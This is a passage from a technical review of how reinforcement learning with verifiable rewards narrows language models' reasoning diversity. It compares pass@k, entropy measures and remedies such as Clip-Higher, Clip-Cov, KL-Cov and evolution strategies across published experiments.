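They also estimated how much a model would lose by always using its most likely token. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the reference solutions to 1,000 math problems and checked its prediction at each position. The actual next token was the model's most likely token at 83.8% of positions and among its eight most likely at 97.5%. They infer that collapse onto the most likely token would eliminate about 16% of valid reasoning paths. But a mismatch may only mean that the model would word the same step differently or solve the problem correctly in another way.

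### Many attempts per problem

Comparing pass@k before and after training is a more direct test. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* for Llama-3.1-8B and for Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They used versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO and sampled up to 128 or 1,024 responses per problem on six math benchmarks.

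The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Similar crossovers occurred in programming and in math problems with images.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, and tested it on those problems, 821 others from the same collection, and MATH500. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256.

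| GRPO steps | Training problems | Other Omni-MATH problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% / 67.2% | 10.2% / 69.1% | 34.5% / 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% / 66.3% | 25.1% / 68.3% | 74.4% / 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% / 65.3% | 27.1% / 66.6% | 75.4% / 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% / 64.3% | 28.3% / 63.9% | 76.3% / 95.4% |

Single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) kept rising on all three sets, but by step 300 pass@256 was below its starting value on each. The losses were small compared with the gains. After 450 steps, pass@256 on the other Omni-MATH problems had fallen by 5.2 points, while pass@1 had risen by 18.1.

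The narrowing is also less widespread than the paper's summary suggests. In a comparison of six algorithms, every trained model had slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH500, and three also did on the other Omni-MATH problems. That comparison used the GRPO model from step 150, when the narrowing had barely begun.

Training seems mostly to shrink the set of problems a model can solve, rather than swap some problems for others. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In one block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model no longer solved four that the base model had solved, and it solved one new one.

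Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR selects among reasoning paths the base model already has. As further evidence, they report that, on the only two problems they checked, the base model assigned the trained model's responses per-token probabilities as high as those of its own more typical responses.

### Problems lost and gained

Pass@k can stay stable while the set of problems a model solves changes. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, therefore compared the starting and trained models problem by problem. They counted a problem as lost if the starting model solved it at least once and the trained model never did, and as gained if the reverse was true. The tests covered mathematics, science, programming, logic and factual questions, with 4,096 or 8,192 responses per math problem and 1,024 or 2,048 for most others.

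| Trained model | Solved by both | Lost | Gained | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 163 | 36 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 175 | 48 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 | 501 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 23 | 16 | 437 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained, but the evidence is weak for the last one, which lost 23 and gained 16. If each of those 39 changes had been equally likely to be a loss or a gain, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. The two 14-billion-parameter models lost under 1% of the problems their starting models had solved, while the smallest models lost 6–7%. Size may not be the reason, since the models were also trained differently.

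ProRL lost variety on a puzzle task that asks for the total number of legs in a group of animals. With one attempt per problem, it solved 28% and its starting model 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model reached 40%, but ProRL only 30%. The extra attempts barely helped ProRL, so it must have repeated much the same mistakes on most of the remaining problems. But on a difficult graph-coloring task, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, and both models still solved every problem within 2,048 attempts.

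Wu, Xuan and colleagues also tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model through 300 steps of DAPO training, sampling 256 responses per problem. On OlympiadBench, a set of 675 competition problems, the model had lost 22 problems it could solve before training and gained 13 new ones by step 30. By step 300 it had lost 61 and gained only 5, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%. On AIME 2025 and Minerva Math, pass@256 rose slightly partway through training but ended below its starting value.

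Training on the same problems does not have to narrow coverage. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways, with DAPO and with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce worked solutions. Supervised fine-tuning caused no net loss of coverage on any of six benchmarks, while DAPO caused a net loss on four. On Minerva Math, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (40.8% versus 36.0%) but much lower with 256 attempts (55.2% versus 66.9%). Worked solutions can contain approaches that the model would rarely sample, so the two methods differ in the source of the responses as well as the update rule.

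### Lucky guesses and other objections

Pass@k is usually scored on the final answer alone, so a lucky guess counts as a solution. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random in that range has a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts, and is almost certain to in 8,192. A base model with more scattered answers could therefore appear to solve more problems without reasoning any better.

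Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six and four of six, leaving out one ambiguous case. They also removed AIME problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, and the base model still overtook the trained one.

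These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains most of the base models' successes at moderate k, but the numbers are small. The checks are less reassuring at thousands of attempts, where Wu, Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that even rare false acceptances can affect the counts. Programming is a better test because a guess is unlikely to pass every unit test. On one version of LiveCodeBench, ProRL-1.5B-v1 again lost more problems than it gained (21 versus 10).

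Wen and colleagues (2025) propose counting a correct answer as a success only if the reasoning is also correct. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues summarize the result, RLVR looks better by that measure than by ordinary pass@k. Part of the base models' lead may therefore come from correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

Another objection is that a large drop in pass@k can reflect a change too small to matter to most users. If a model's chance of solving a problem falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, pass@1024 drops from 99% to 40%, but a user who asks once would hardly notice. Failing a problem 1,024 times also doesn't show that the model can't solve it, since its success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Yue and colleagues reply that they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's ability, not its practical value. Small probabilities also matter for further training because they determine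 whether a rare approach ever appears among the rollouts.

With thousands of attempts, a base model may also solve so many problems that few new ones are left for the trained model to solve. ProRL's starting model solved 1,411 of 1,547 math problems. This ceiling limits the possible gains but cannot explain a net loss, because testing an unchanged model twice would produce as many gains as losses on average.

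The comparison also depends on how strictly the checker treats formatting. Wu, Xuan and colleagues accepted answers from the starting model in several formats that the original checker would have rejected. This makes the test of reasoning fairer by removing apparent gains that came only from learning the format. The checker's strictness may partly explain why ProRL's developers report that prolonged training widens coverage.

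### Does the narrowing come from the training method?

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared GRPO with a method that uses the same kind of reward but a different update. An evolution strategy creates $N$ copies of the model, adds different random noise to the parameters of each, and scores their responses. It then moves the original model's parameters $\theta$ toward the changes that scored well:

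$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the noise in copy $i$, $z_i$ is that copy's reward relative to the others, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The method never calculates which tokens to make more or less likely.

The researchers used 32 copies for the evolution strategy and eight rollouts per prompt for GRPO, so both methods used about the same amount of computation. They trained the first three models in the table on GSM8K and the last on DeepScaleR, a harder math dataset. Each cell shows pass@1 followed by pass@32, averaged over six varied benchmarks in the first three rows and four math benchmarks in the last.

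| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 41.0% / 80.2% | 42.9% / 79.9% | 41.5% / 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.1% / 78.6% | 47.1% / 77.0% | 45.9% / 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.1% / 83.0% | 61.0% / 81.5% | 59.6% / 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7% / 77.4% | 52.9% / 78.0% | 49.9% / 78.9% |

GRPO raised pass@1 for all four models but lowered pass@32 for three. The evolution strategy had a higher pass@32 than GRPO on all four. On the smallest Qwen model, Ba and colleagues also found that token entropy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell substantially under GRPO but stayed nearly level under the evolution strategy.

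Two of the six benchmarks, GPQA and CommonsenseQA, are multiple-choice tests, so varied guesses can raise pass@k. Random guessing among GPQA's four options would give a pass@16 of 99%, while the smallest model scored 87% before training. Without these two tests, the evolution strategy's average pass@32 is still about one to three points higher than GRPO's for each of the first three models.

These results suggest that rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily reduce a model's variety, and that the update rule affects whether it does. But the evolution strategy also improved single-attempt accuracy less, and slightly lowered it for the 7-billion-parameter model. It may preserve variety partly because it changes the model's behavior less. Comparing the two methods at equal pass@1 would be more informative. Testing larger values of k would also help, since many of the crossovers Yue and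 colleagues found occur beyond 32 attempts.

### Where a response branches

A model's reasoning branches at a few high-entropy positions, while most tokens leave little choice. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), Wang and colleagues found that about 20% of the tokens in a model's reasoning have high entropy, and that most of these are connectives such as "wait" and "thus". To test how much the high-entropy tokens contribute to learning, they trained with gradients from those tokens alone. According to Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, this matched training on all tokens.

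The result fits the idea that reinforcement learning mainly changes decisions at these forks, but it also follows partly from the softmax. The sampled token's logit moves in proportion to $1 - p$, so for the same advantage, the logit of a token with a probability of 0.99 moves only a thirtieth as far as that of a token with a probability of 0.70. Discarding the near-certain tokens therefore removes a much smaller share of the gradient than of the tokens.

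Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch*, apply the same idea to entropy collapse. They argue that the model becomes overconfident too early at a few decision points, rather than losing entropy evenly across a response. Their method scores every token and applies a KL penalty only to the top 5% or so. It improved results on math benchmarks across several model sizes and architectures, whether the rewards came from a checker or from the model's own internal signals. A penalty on so few tokens could hardly work if every position mattered equally, but the improvement doesn't prove that overconfidence at those positions caused the collapse.

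Losing these decision points would barely change average token entropy. If entropy fell from 0.7 nats to zero at 20 of them in a 1,000-token response, the average would fall by only 0.014 nats.

### Variety that token entropy counts and misses

Yue and colleagues tested whether restoring entropy would restore the lost coverage by raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. On AMC 2023, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 increased entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the narrowing. A higher temperature flattens each next-token distribution without changing how the tokens rank, so it cannot undo a change in which approaches the model prefers.

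Token entropy can rise while the final answers become more alike. Wu, Xuan and colleagues sampled 32 responses per math problem, grouped those with the same final answer, and calculated the entropy across the groups.

| Trained model | Token entropy, before and after | Answer entropy, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 0.44, 0.52 | 1.30, 0.66 | 54.5%, 65.4% |
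| DAPO-32B | 0.18, 0.29 | 1.61, 0.61 | 43.0%, 61.3% |

In ProRL, answer entropy fell from the equivalent of 3.7 equally likely answers per problem to 1.9. Some of that drop comes from learning, because a math problem usually has one correct answer and a more accurate model gives it more often. But greater accuracy cannot explain all such drops. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) measured answer entropy over 256 responses per question in two small Qwen models and found that it fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base model almost never solved. On the harder questions, the trained models often concentrated on wrong answers.

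High token entropy may also reflect little more than the choice of connecting words. Papamichalis and Ruane separate the two by listing 71 reasoning connectives along with formatting tokens, which they call scaffolding, and treating all other tokens as content. If $s$ is the probability that the next token is scaffolding, the entropy at a position is exactly

$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H_{\text{scaffold}} + (1-s)\,H_{\text{content}}$$

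The first term is the uncertainty about whether scaffolding or content comes next. The other two are the uncertainties within each group, weighted by that group's probability.

Suppose that at one position the model is equally likely to write a connective or a content token, with four equally likely connectives but only one possible content token. The entropy is 0.69 + 0.5 × 1.39 ≈ 1.39 nats, none of which comes from choosing between content tokens. At another position, the model must write one of three equally likely numbers, so the entropy is 1.10 nats. The first position has higher raw entropy, although only the choice at the second affects the calculation.

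Among the 20% of positions with the highest entropy, scaffolding accounted for 19–24% in general-purpose, coding and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, and 26–41% in models with extra mathematical training or training on a stronger model's reasoning. Content therefore accounted for most of these positions in both groups. Scaffolding can still steer what follows, since a connective such as "wait" often begins a correction. In one reasoning model, Papamichalis and Ruane found that the choice of connective carried 0.81 nats of information about the next content token. Their two preregistered training experiments both gave null results, so the split between scaffolding and content is better supported as a way to interpret entropy than as a way to improve training.

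Variety in content is useful only if some of it leads to correct solutions. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) therefore separate the entropy of correct and incorrect responses. They trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models using GRPO and five related methods, and compared each result with the base model. Incorrect responses had higher average token entropy than correct ones in all 12 cases. The difference persisted among responses to the same questions, and was statistically clear in 10 of the 12 cases.

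Entropy can fall without any loss of variety among correct solutions. If incorrect responses average 0.4 nats per token and correct ones 0.2, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% lowers the overall average from 0.36 to 0.24 nats, even if the average within each group stays the same.

Yu and colleagues tested whether correct solutions also grew more alike. They grouped the solutions by mathematical strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies, $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy over strategies. For example, two strategies with shares of 70% and 30% count as 1.84, and shares of 95% and 5% count as 1.22. A model that moved from the first split to the second would keep 66% of its effective number of strategies.

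Every trained model with a reported result kept less strategy diversity than its base model had, but the losses were mostly modest. Retention ranged from 83.7% to 99.9% for the smaller model and from 85.9% to 96.2% for the larger one. One method, GTPO, drove token entropy close to zero early in training and still kept about 84% in the smaller model and 86% in the larger. These percentages can make a loss look milder than it is because the measure has a floor. If a base model used the equivalent of 1.3 strategies per problem, a model reduced to a single strategy would still show 77% retention.

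Methods that retained more strategies also tended to have higher pass@64. The rank correlation was 0.81 across six methods for the smaller model and 1.00 across five methods for the larger. This evidence is preliminary because there were few methods, each was trained only once, and a language model judged whether the reasoning was valid. It suggests that coverage depends more on keeping several correct strategies than on keeping token entropy high.

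## Which training changes keep entropy up, and do they help?

Several changes to training keep entropy up, but they improve accuracy only in some settings. The largest gains come from a 32-billion-parameter model and from runs that make eight updates per batch. In a comparison on one 7-billion-parameter model, final entropy differed thirtyfold between methods, but average accuracy hardly varied.

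### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

An entropy bonus adds $\alpha H$ to the training objective, where the coefficient $\alpha$ sets its strength. Its effect on the logit of token $k$ follows from the score $S_k$ that Wang and colleagues use:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k\,(H + \log p_k) = -S_k$$

The entropy bonus lowers the logits of tokens more likely than $e^{-H}$ and raises the others. In the example with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the logits change in proportion to −0.27, +0.16 and +0.11.

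This formula doesn't include rewards, so the bonus makes wrong tokens more likely along with right ones. It also keeps acting on prompts where every rollout earns the same reward and the advantages are therefore zero. Its effect weakens as the distribution sharpens. If two tokens have probabilities of 99.7% and 0.3%, the entropy gradient for the leading logit is only −0.017, so a bonus too weak to stop entropy from falling early has even less effect later.

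Cui and colleagues tried four coefficients. Values of 0.0001 and 0.001 made little difference, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A value of 0.005 held entropy steady, but the model did no better than the baselines. The right value varies between setups. Jin and colleagues found that 0.001 was enough to soften the collapse, while 0.002 made entropy rise continuously late in training. In a run by Xu and colleagues with a coefficient of 0.01, entropy began to grow out of control after about 400 steps.

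Adaptive entropy regularization, the self-adjusting bonus with which Jin and colleagues kept entropy near its starting value, avoids the need for a fixed coefficient.

An entropy bonus can reduce a model's overconfidence, which accuracy doesn't measure. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its correct responses higher probabilities than its incorrect ones. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised both sets of probabilities and narrowed the gap, so the model's confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Positive bonus coefficients reduced this overconfidence, and a negative one made it worse.

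A KL penalty instead ties the model to a reference model. If the objective is expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

In theory, a KL penalty should preserve variety among correct responses. Two correct responses have the same reward, so under the ideal policy their probabilities keep the ratio they had in the reference model. In practice, Cui and colleagues found that the penalty kept entropy stable but made the model less accurate. One possible reason is that the penalty also limits changes that would increase reward, and real training stops well before it reaches the ideal policy.

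### The higher clipping limit

Clip-Higher, which DAPO introduced in March 2025, raises the upper clipping limit to 28%, so unlikely tokens in correct responses can gain more probability from each batch. It has no effect when each batch is used for only one update.

Its effect on accuracy varies widely. The table compares AIME 2024 scores under the two limits. The last score is calculated from percentage differences that Wu and colleagues report.

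| Experiment | Model | 20% limit | 28% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 18.1% |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 21.8% | 35.6% |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.4% | 33.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.7% | 30.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.3% | 39.7% |

One AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the small differences mean little, but the gains for the 32-billion-parameter model and Qwen3-8B-Base are substantial. Wu and colleagues got their best score, 40.6%, with a limit of 26%. Performance still plateaued later at every limit they tried.

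Clip-Higher also has no target for entropy. Cui and colleagues saw early improvement, followed by instability and declining performance.

### The tokens that Clip-Cov and KL-Cov change

Cui and colleagues propose two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that act only on tokens with high covariance scores $c_i$, where $c_i$ is a token's centered log-probability times its centered advantage.

Clip-Cov randomly selects 0.02% of the tokens in a batch from those that score between 1 and 5, and removes their gradients. KL-Cov penalizes changes in the probabilities of the highest-scoring tokens from their values at sampling. The penalty applies to the top 0.2% of tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and the top 0.02% for the 32-billion-parameter one. In a batch of 2,048 responses with 1,000 tokens each, 0.02% is about 410 tokens, or one for every five responses.

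The highest scores, as calculated earlier, almost certainly belong to unlikely tokens in incorrect responses. Cui and colleagues describe collapse mainly as the reinforcement of confident answers, which would instead suggest that these methods hold back likely tokens in correct responses.

If the average advantage is near zero, the score of a rewarded token has an upper limit that depends on the entropy:

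$$c_i \le A_i \times H$$

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight rollouts per prompt, the limit is 0.97 if the starting entropy is 0.366 nats, as Jin and colleagues measured, and 0.66 if it is about 0.25 nats, as Xu and colleagues found. Both limits are below Clip-Cov's minimum of 1, so it could select only penalized tokens.

The same holds for KL-Cov. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, tokens in the top 2% of scores but outside the top 0.2% average about 1.19, so every token in the top 0.2% must score at least that, which is again more than a rewarded token could score.

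These conclusions depend on the batch's entropy, which must exceed about 0.38 nats for rewarded tokens to enter the Clip-Cov range and about 0.45 nats for them to enter the top 0.2%. The starting values above come from the math version of the model, so Qwen2.5-7B could start with higher entropy. But the limit on a rewarded token's score drops as entropy falls, and at 0.1 nats it is 0.26.

How unlikely a penalized token must be depends on the prompt. The next table assumes an entropy of 0.366 nats.

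| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of an incorrect rollout | Token probabilities in the Clip-Cov range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.38 | 0.000001 to 0.05 |
| 2 | −0.58 | 0.0001 to 0.12 |
| 4 | −1.00 | 0.005 to 0.26 |
| 7 | −2.65 | 0.10 to 0.47 |

In the last row, tokens with a probability below 0.10 score above Clip-Cov's upper bound of 5, so Clip-Cov does not apply to them. These are the rarest tokens in the only failure on an easy prompt, and they get the strongest penalty in the table. KL-Cov has no upper bound, so it would apply to them.

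Clip-Cov and KL-Cov therefore mostly stop unusual mistakes from losing more probability, and do little to limit how strongly usual answers are reinforced. The lower clipping limit has a similar effect. Clip-Cov can act from the first update on a batch, but KL-Cov acts only once the probabilities have started to change, so it should have no effect with one update per batch.

In the pseudocode from Cui and colleagues, KL-Cov also drops the ordinary clipping limits that Clip-Cov keeps. Removing the limits can raise entropy by itself, but KL-Cov's penalty probably accounts for most of the increase, because in the runs by Jin and colleagues KL-Cov ended with about three times the entropy of the run without clipping.

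### Larger gains in a larger model

Cui and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary GRPO and Clip-Higher on seven math benchmarks. They made eight updates per batch. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training software they used, gives the same scores.

| Method | 7B, average | 32B, average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, AIME 2025 | 32B, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 16.2 | 84.2 |
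| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 22.3 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 22.7 | 87.0 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 30.8 | 84.6 |

KL-Cov improved the average by 2.0 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the 32-billion-parameter model. When entropy had leveled off under GRPO, it was still more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. Cui and colleagues suggest that the larger model benefits more because pretraining gave it more abilities to uncover through exploration, but two model sizes are too few to establish that the benefit grows with size.

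The reported averages differ from the simple means of the seven scores by up to 1.3 points. For the larger model, the simple means are 45.2, 46.5, 50.6 and 51.6, which leaves the order unchanged. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they are 39.1, 39.8, 41.7 and 41.1, which puts Clip-Cov ahead of KL-Cov. The difference between those two methods is therefore too small to rank them at this size.

Yu and colleagues found no stable ranking either. In their runs, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy across five benchmarks for the 3-billion-parameter model (27.8%), but KL-Cov had the highest for the 7-billion-parameter model (35.7%). On MATH500, DAPO gave the larger model its highest single-attempt accuracy, while KL-Cov gave it a higher pass@64 than DAPO did (94.0% versus 92.6%).

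### Reweighting positive advantages

Jin and colleagues propose giving less weight to tokens with positive advantages when entropy is low. Their method multiplies the loss on these tokens by $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, and leaves the loss on tokens with negative advantages unchanged. In the entropy-guided version, $\lambda$ starts at 0, so the model at first learns only from tokens with negative advantages. At each step, $\lambda$ rises by 0.05 if entropy is at or above the target and falls by 0.05 if it is below. With a target of 0.2 nats, entropy ended at 0.187.

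Two other versions raise $\lambda$ on a fixed schedule. One keeps it at 0 for the first half of training and then increases it steadily to 1. The other increases it after each pass through the data. In both, entropy first rose and then declined as the rewarded tokens gained weight.

### A comparison on one model

Jin and colleagues tested this method and the main alternatives on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with four updates per batch. The last column shows the average pass@64 on LiveCodeBench and IF-Eval, the two non-math tests.

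| Method | Final entropy (nats) | Average math accuracy | Math pass@64 | Pass@64 outside math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.366 | 20.4% | 68.4% | 55.3% |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 52.5% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 49.3% |
| Adaptive regularization | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 51.1% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 51.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 51.6% |
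| Reweighting (entropy-guided) | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 50.0% |

Clip-Higher ended with 30 times the entropy of ordinary GRPO, but all the methods were within about two points of each other in average math accuracy, and higher entropy did not consistently go with higher accuracy. Entropy-Adv, which adds an entropy term to the advantage to encourage exploratory tokens, ended with slightly lower entropy than GRPO (0.017 nats) but scored 45.5%, almost as high as the best run in the table.

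Pass@64 on the math tests improved more clearly. Every method that kept entropy up beat GRPO, and Clip-Cov beat it by 4.6 points. Chance on the small AIME tests cannot explain all of this gain. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, pass@64 was 95.6% before training, 90.8% with GRPO and 95.8% with Clip-Cov. On Minerva Math, the corresponding figures were 60.3%, 55.5% and 62.5%. Clip-Cov seems to prevent some of the narrowing that ordinary GRPO causes.

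A run with only one update per batch and no special method did nearly as well as the remedies. It had a math pass@64 of 74.4% and an average accuracy of 44.1%. The remedies may therefore work partly by undoing harm from repeated updates on the same responses.

Overall pass@64 outside math fell below the starting model's 55.3% in every run in the table, and every remedy scored lower than ordinary GRPO. The decline comes entirely from IF-Eval, where pass@64 dropped from 80.5% to between 66% and 70%. On LiveCodeBench, it rose from 30.2% to between 32% and 35%. High entropy in math responses evidently does not preserve the range of responses a model can give to other kinds of prompt.

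The remedies brought larger gains in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, who used the same model but made eight updates per batch. Clip-Cov scored 50.7% and GRPO 45.5%. The number of updates may explain why the gains were larger. In the runs by Jin and colleagues, going from one update to four did not lower average accuracy, so the remedies had less lost accuracy to recover.

### Entropy explosion

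A remedy can also push entropy too high, as an entropy bonus of 0.01 did. Wu and colleagues found that tokens with negative advantages drove most of the early surge in entropy in their DAPO run with Clip-Higher. Jin and colleagues also found high entropy when they trained a model only on non-positive advantages. Of all their runs, that model had the lowest pass@64 outside math, at 44.3%.

Entropy control does not guarantee stability over a long run. In Yu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov run, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every rollout fails, the advantages are mostly zero, so training gets almost no signal to correct the problem. The covariance scores are also near zero, so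 Clip-Cov has few tokens to act on.

Wu and colleagues try to prevent both collapse and explosion by changing how GRPO calculates advantages. Their method, Quantile Advantage Estimation, replaces the mean reward of a group with a quantile. When rewards are 0 or 1 and $K = 0.4$, the quantile is 0 if at most 60% of the rollouts are correct and 1 otherwise. The next table gives the advantages for groups of eight rollouts.

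| Correct rollouts out of 8 | GRPO: correct, incorrect | Quantile: correct, incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65, −0.38 | +3.02, 0 |
| 4 | +1.00, −1.00 | +2.00, 0 |
| 5 | +0.77, −1.29 | 0, −2.07 |
| 7 | +0.38, −2.65 | 0, −3.02 |

Wu and colleagues train the model only on successes for hard prompts and only on failures for easy ones, so about 80% of responses get an advantage of zero. They report steadier entropy and higher single-attempt accuracy on three math competitions, while pass@16 stayed about the same. The gains held for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models and when the researchers combined the method with Clip-Cov or KL-Cov.

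They also offer a proof that, of all baselines between 0 and 1, the quantile gives the lowest entropy change on hard prompts and the highest on easy ones. The proof takes the logit change to be $\eta\,p_a A_a$, which is correct only if the advantages average to zero under the policy. A baseline of 0 or 1 breaks that condition. In the full expression, $\eta\,p_a(A_a - \sum_j p_j A_j)$, any constant baseline cancels. For large groups sampled from the current policy, the method should therefore produce the same average update as GRPO.

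Clipping may explain the measured effect better, because only the upper limit applies on hard prompts and only the lower one on easy prompts. Testing the method with one update per batch would show whether clipping is responsible.

### Balancing updates that raise and lower entropy

On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization (OPEFO), the method that Xu and colleagues propose, works without clipping. For each token, it estimates whether the update will raise or lower entropy, using the token's advantage, its probability and the entropy at its position. Clip-Cov compares a token with the batch average, whereas this estimate compares it with the alternatives at the same position. OPEFO then multiplies the updates that raise entropy by $1 + \lambda$ and those that lower it by $1 - \lambda$, with

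$$\lambda = \frac{D - U}{D + U}$$

where $U$ is the total estimated increase in the batch and $D$ the total estimated decrease. If $D$ is 6 and $U$ is 4, then $\lambda$ is 0.2, and both totals become 4.8. The aim is to keep entropy where it is instead of steering it to a chosen target.

Xu and colleagues compared OPEFO with other methods on six math benchmarks. The two runs marked "one update" updated the model once per batch, and the others updated it eight times.

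| Method | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.5% |
| Entropy bonus (0.01) | 47.8% |
| Clip-Higher | 49.8% |
| KL-Cov | 50.5% |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7% |
| GRPO, one update | 50.1% |
| OPEFO, one update | 52.4% |

Switching to one update accounted for 4.6 of OPEFO's 6.9-point advantage over ordinary GRPO, even though entropy still collapsed. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the switch raised the average from 44.8% to 50.1%, and OPEFO raised it to 51.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came without entropy control. The runs with one update also used a higher learning rate, which could have contributed.

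The remaining gain of about two points is uncertain. For each method, Xu and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average on the test benchmarks, which tends to inflate scores. They also give an average $\lambda$ of only 0.001, which means that decreases outweighed increases by about 0.2%. Such a small correction can affect entropy, since the net change is a small difference between two large totals, but it is harder to see how it would add two points of accuracy. When they fixed $\lambda$ at 0.001, the model scored 49.8%, slightly less than GRPO with one update. (The table for that experiment suggests a clear gain, but its baseline row repeats the scores of ordinary GRPO with eight updates.)

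Their results on variety are also mixed. On AIME 2024, OPEFO had the highest pass@64 (68.4%), but Clip-Higher (63.3%) and Clip-Cov (64.7%) were below GRPO (65.6%). Jin and colleagues, by contrast, found higher math pass@64 with both of these methods. These figures need some caution, because the reported pass@16 for the entropy bonus is lower than its pass@8, which cannot happen if both come from the same responses.

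### Recipes from model developers

DAPO, published in 2025 by ByteDance and academic partners, drops the KL penalty and uses Clip-Higher. According to Wu and colleagues, it also leaves out prompts whose rollouts are all correct or all incorrect. Jin and colleagues' model averaged 44.0% accuracy on math when trained with DAPO, the same as with Clip-Higher alone.

Adaptive entropy regularization comes from the Skywork-OR1 technical report, which used a target of 0.2 nats. Jin and colleagues tested that target on a different model, which scored 43.1%, two points below ordinary GRPO and below the run with a target of 0.366. Because the models differ, this result doesn't show that the method was a poor choice for Skywork-OR1.

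QwenLong-L1.5, an Alibaba model for reasoning over long texts, used nearly the opposite intervention. According to Jin and colleagues, its training method drops the gradients of responses with negative advantages, depending on the model's current entropy. Training without negative advantages lowered entropy in Jin and colleagues' own runs, so QwenLong's method can probably restrain entropy when it is too high, a problem that Clip-Higher would make worse.

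## Can a rare strategy grow while entropy is falling?

A rare strategy can grow while entropy falls if it gets more reward than the common ones and the model samples it often enough, because updates depend on reward as well as frequency. But the ordinary policy gradient amplifies rare strategies extremely slowly, and a strategy that never appears in a rollout gets no reward. A rare strategy that is only as good as the common ones usually stays rare or becomes rarer.

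### The self-limiting argument

Some researchers hold that reinforcement learning closes off its own route to unusual behavior. The argument runs as follows:

1. Updates concentrate probability on strategies the model already uses often.
2. As probability concentrates, unusual strategies appear in fewer rollouts.
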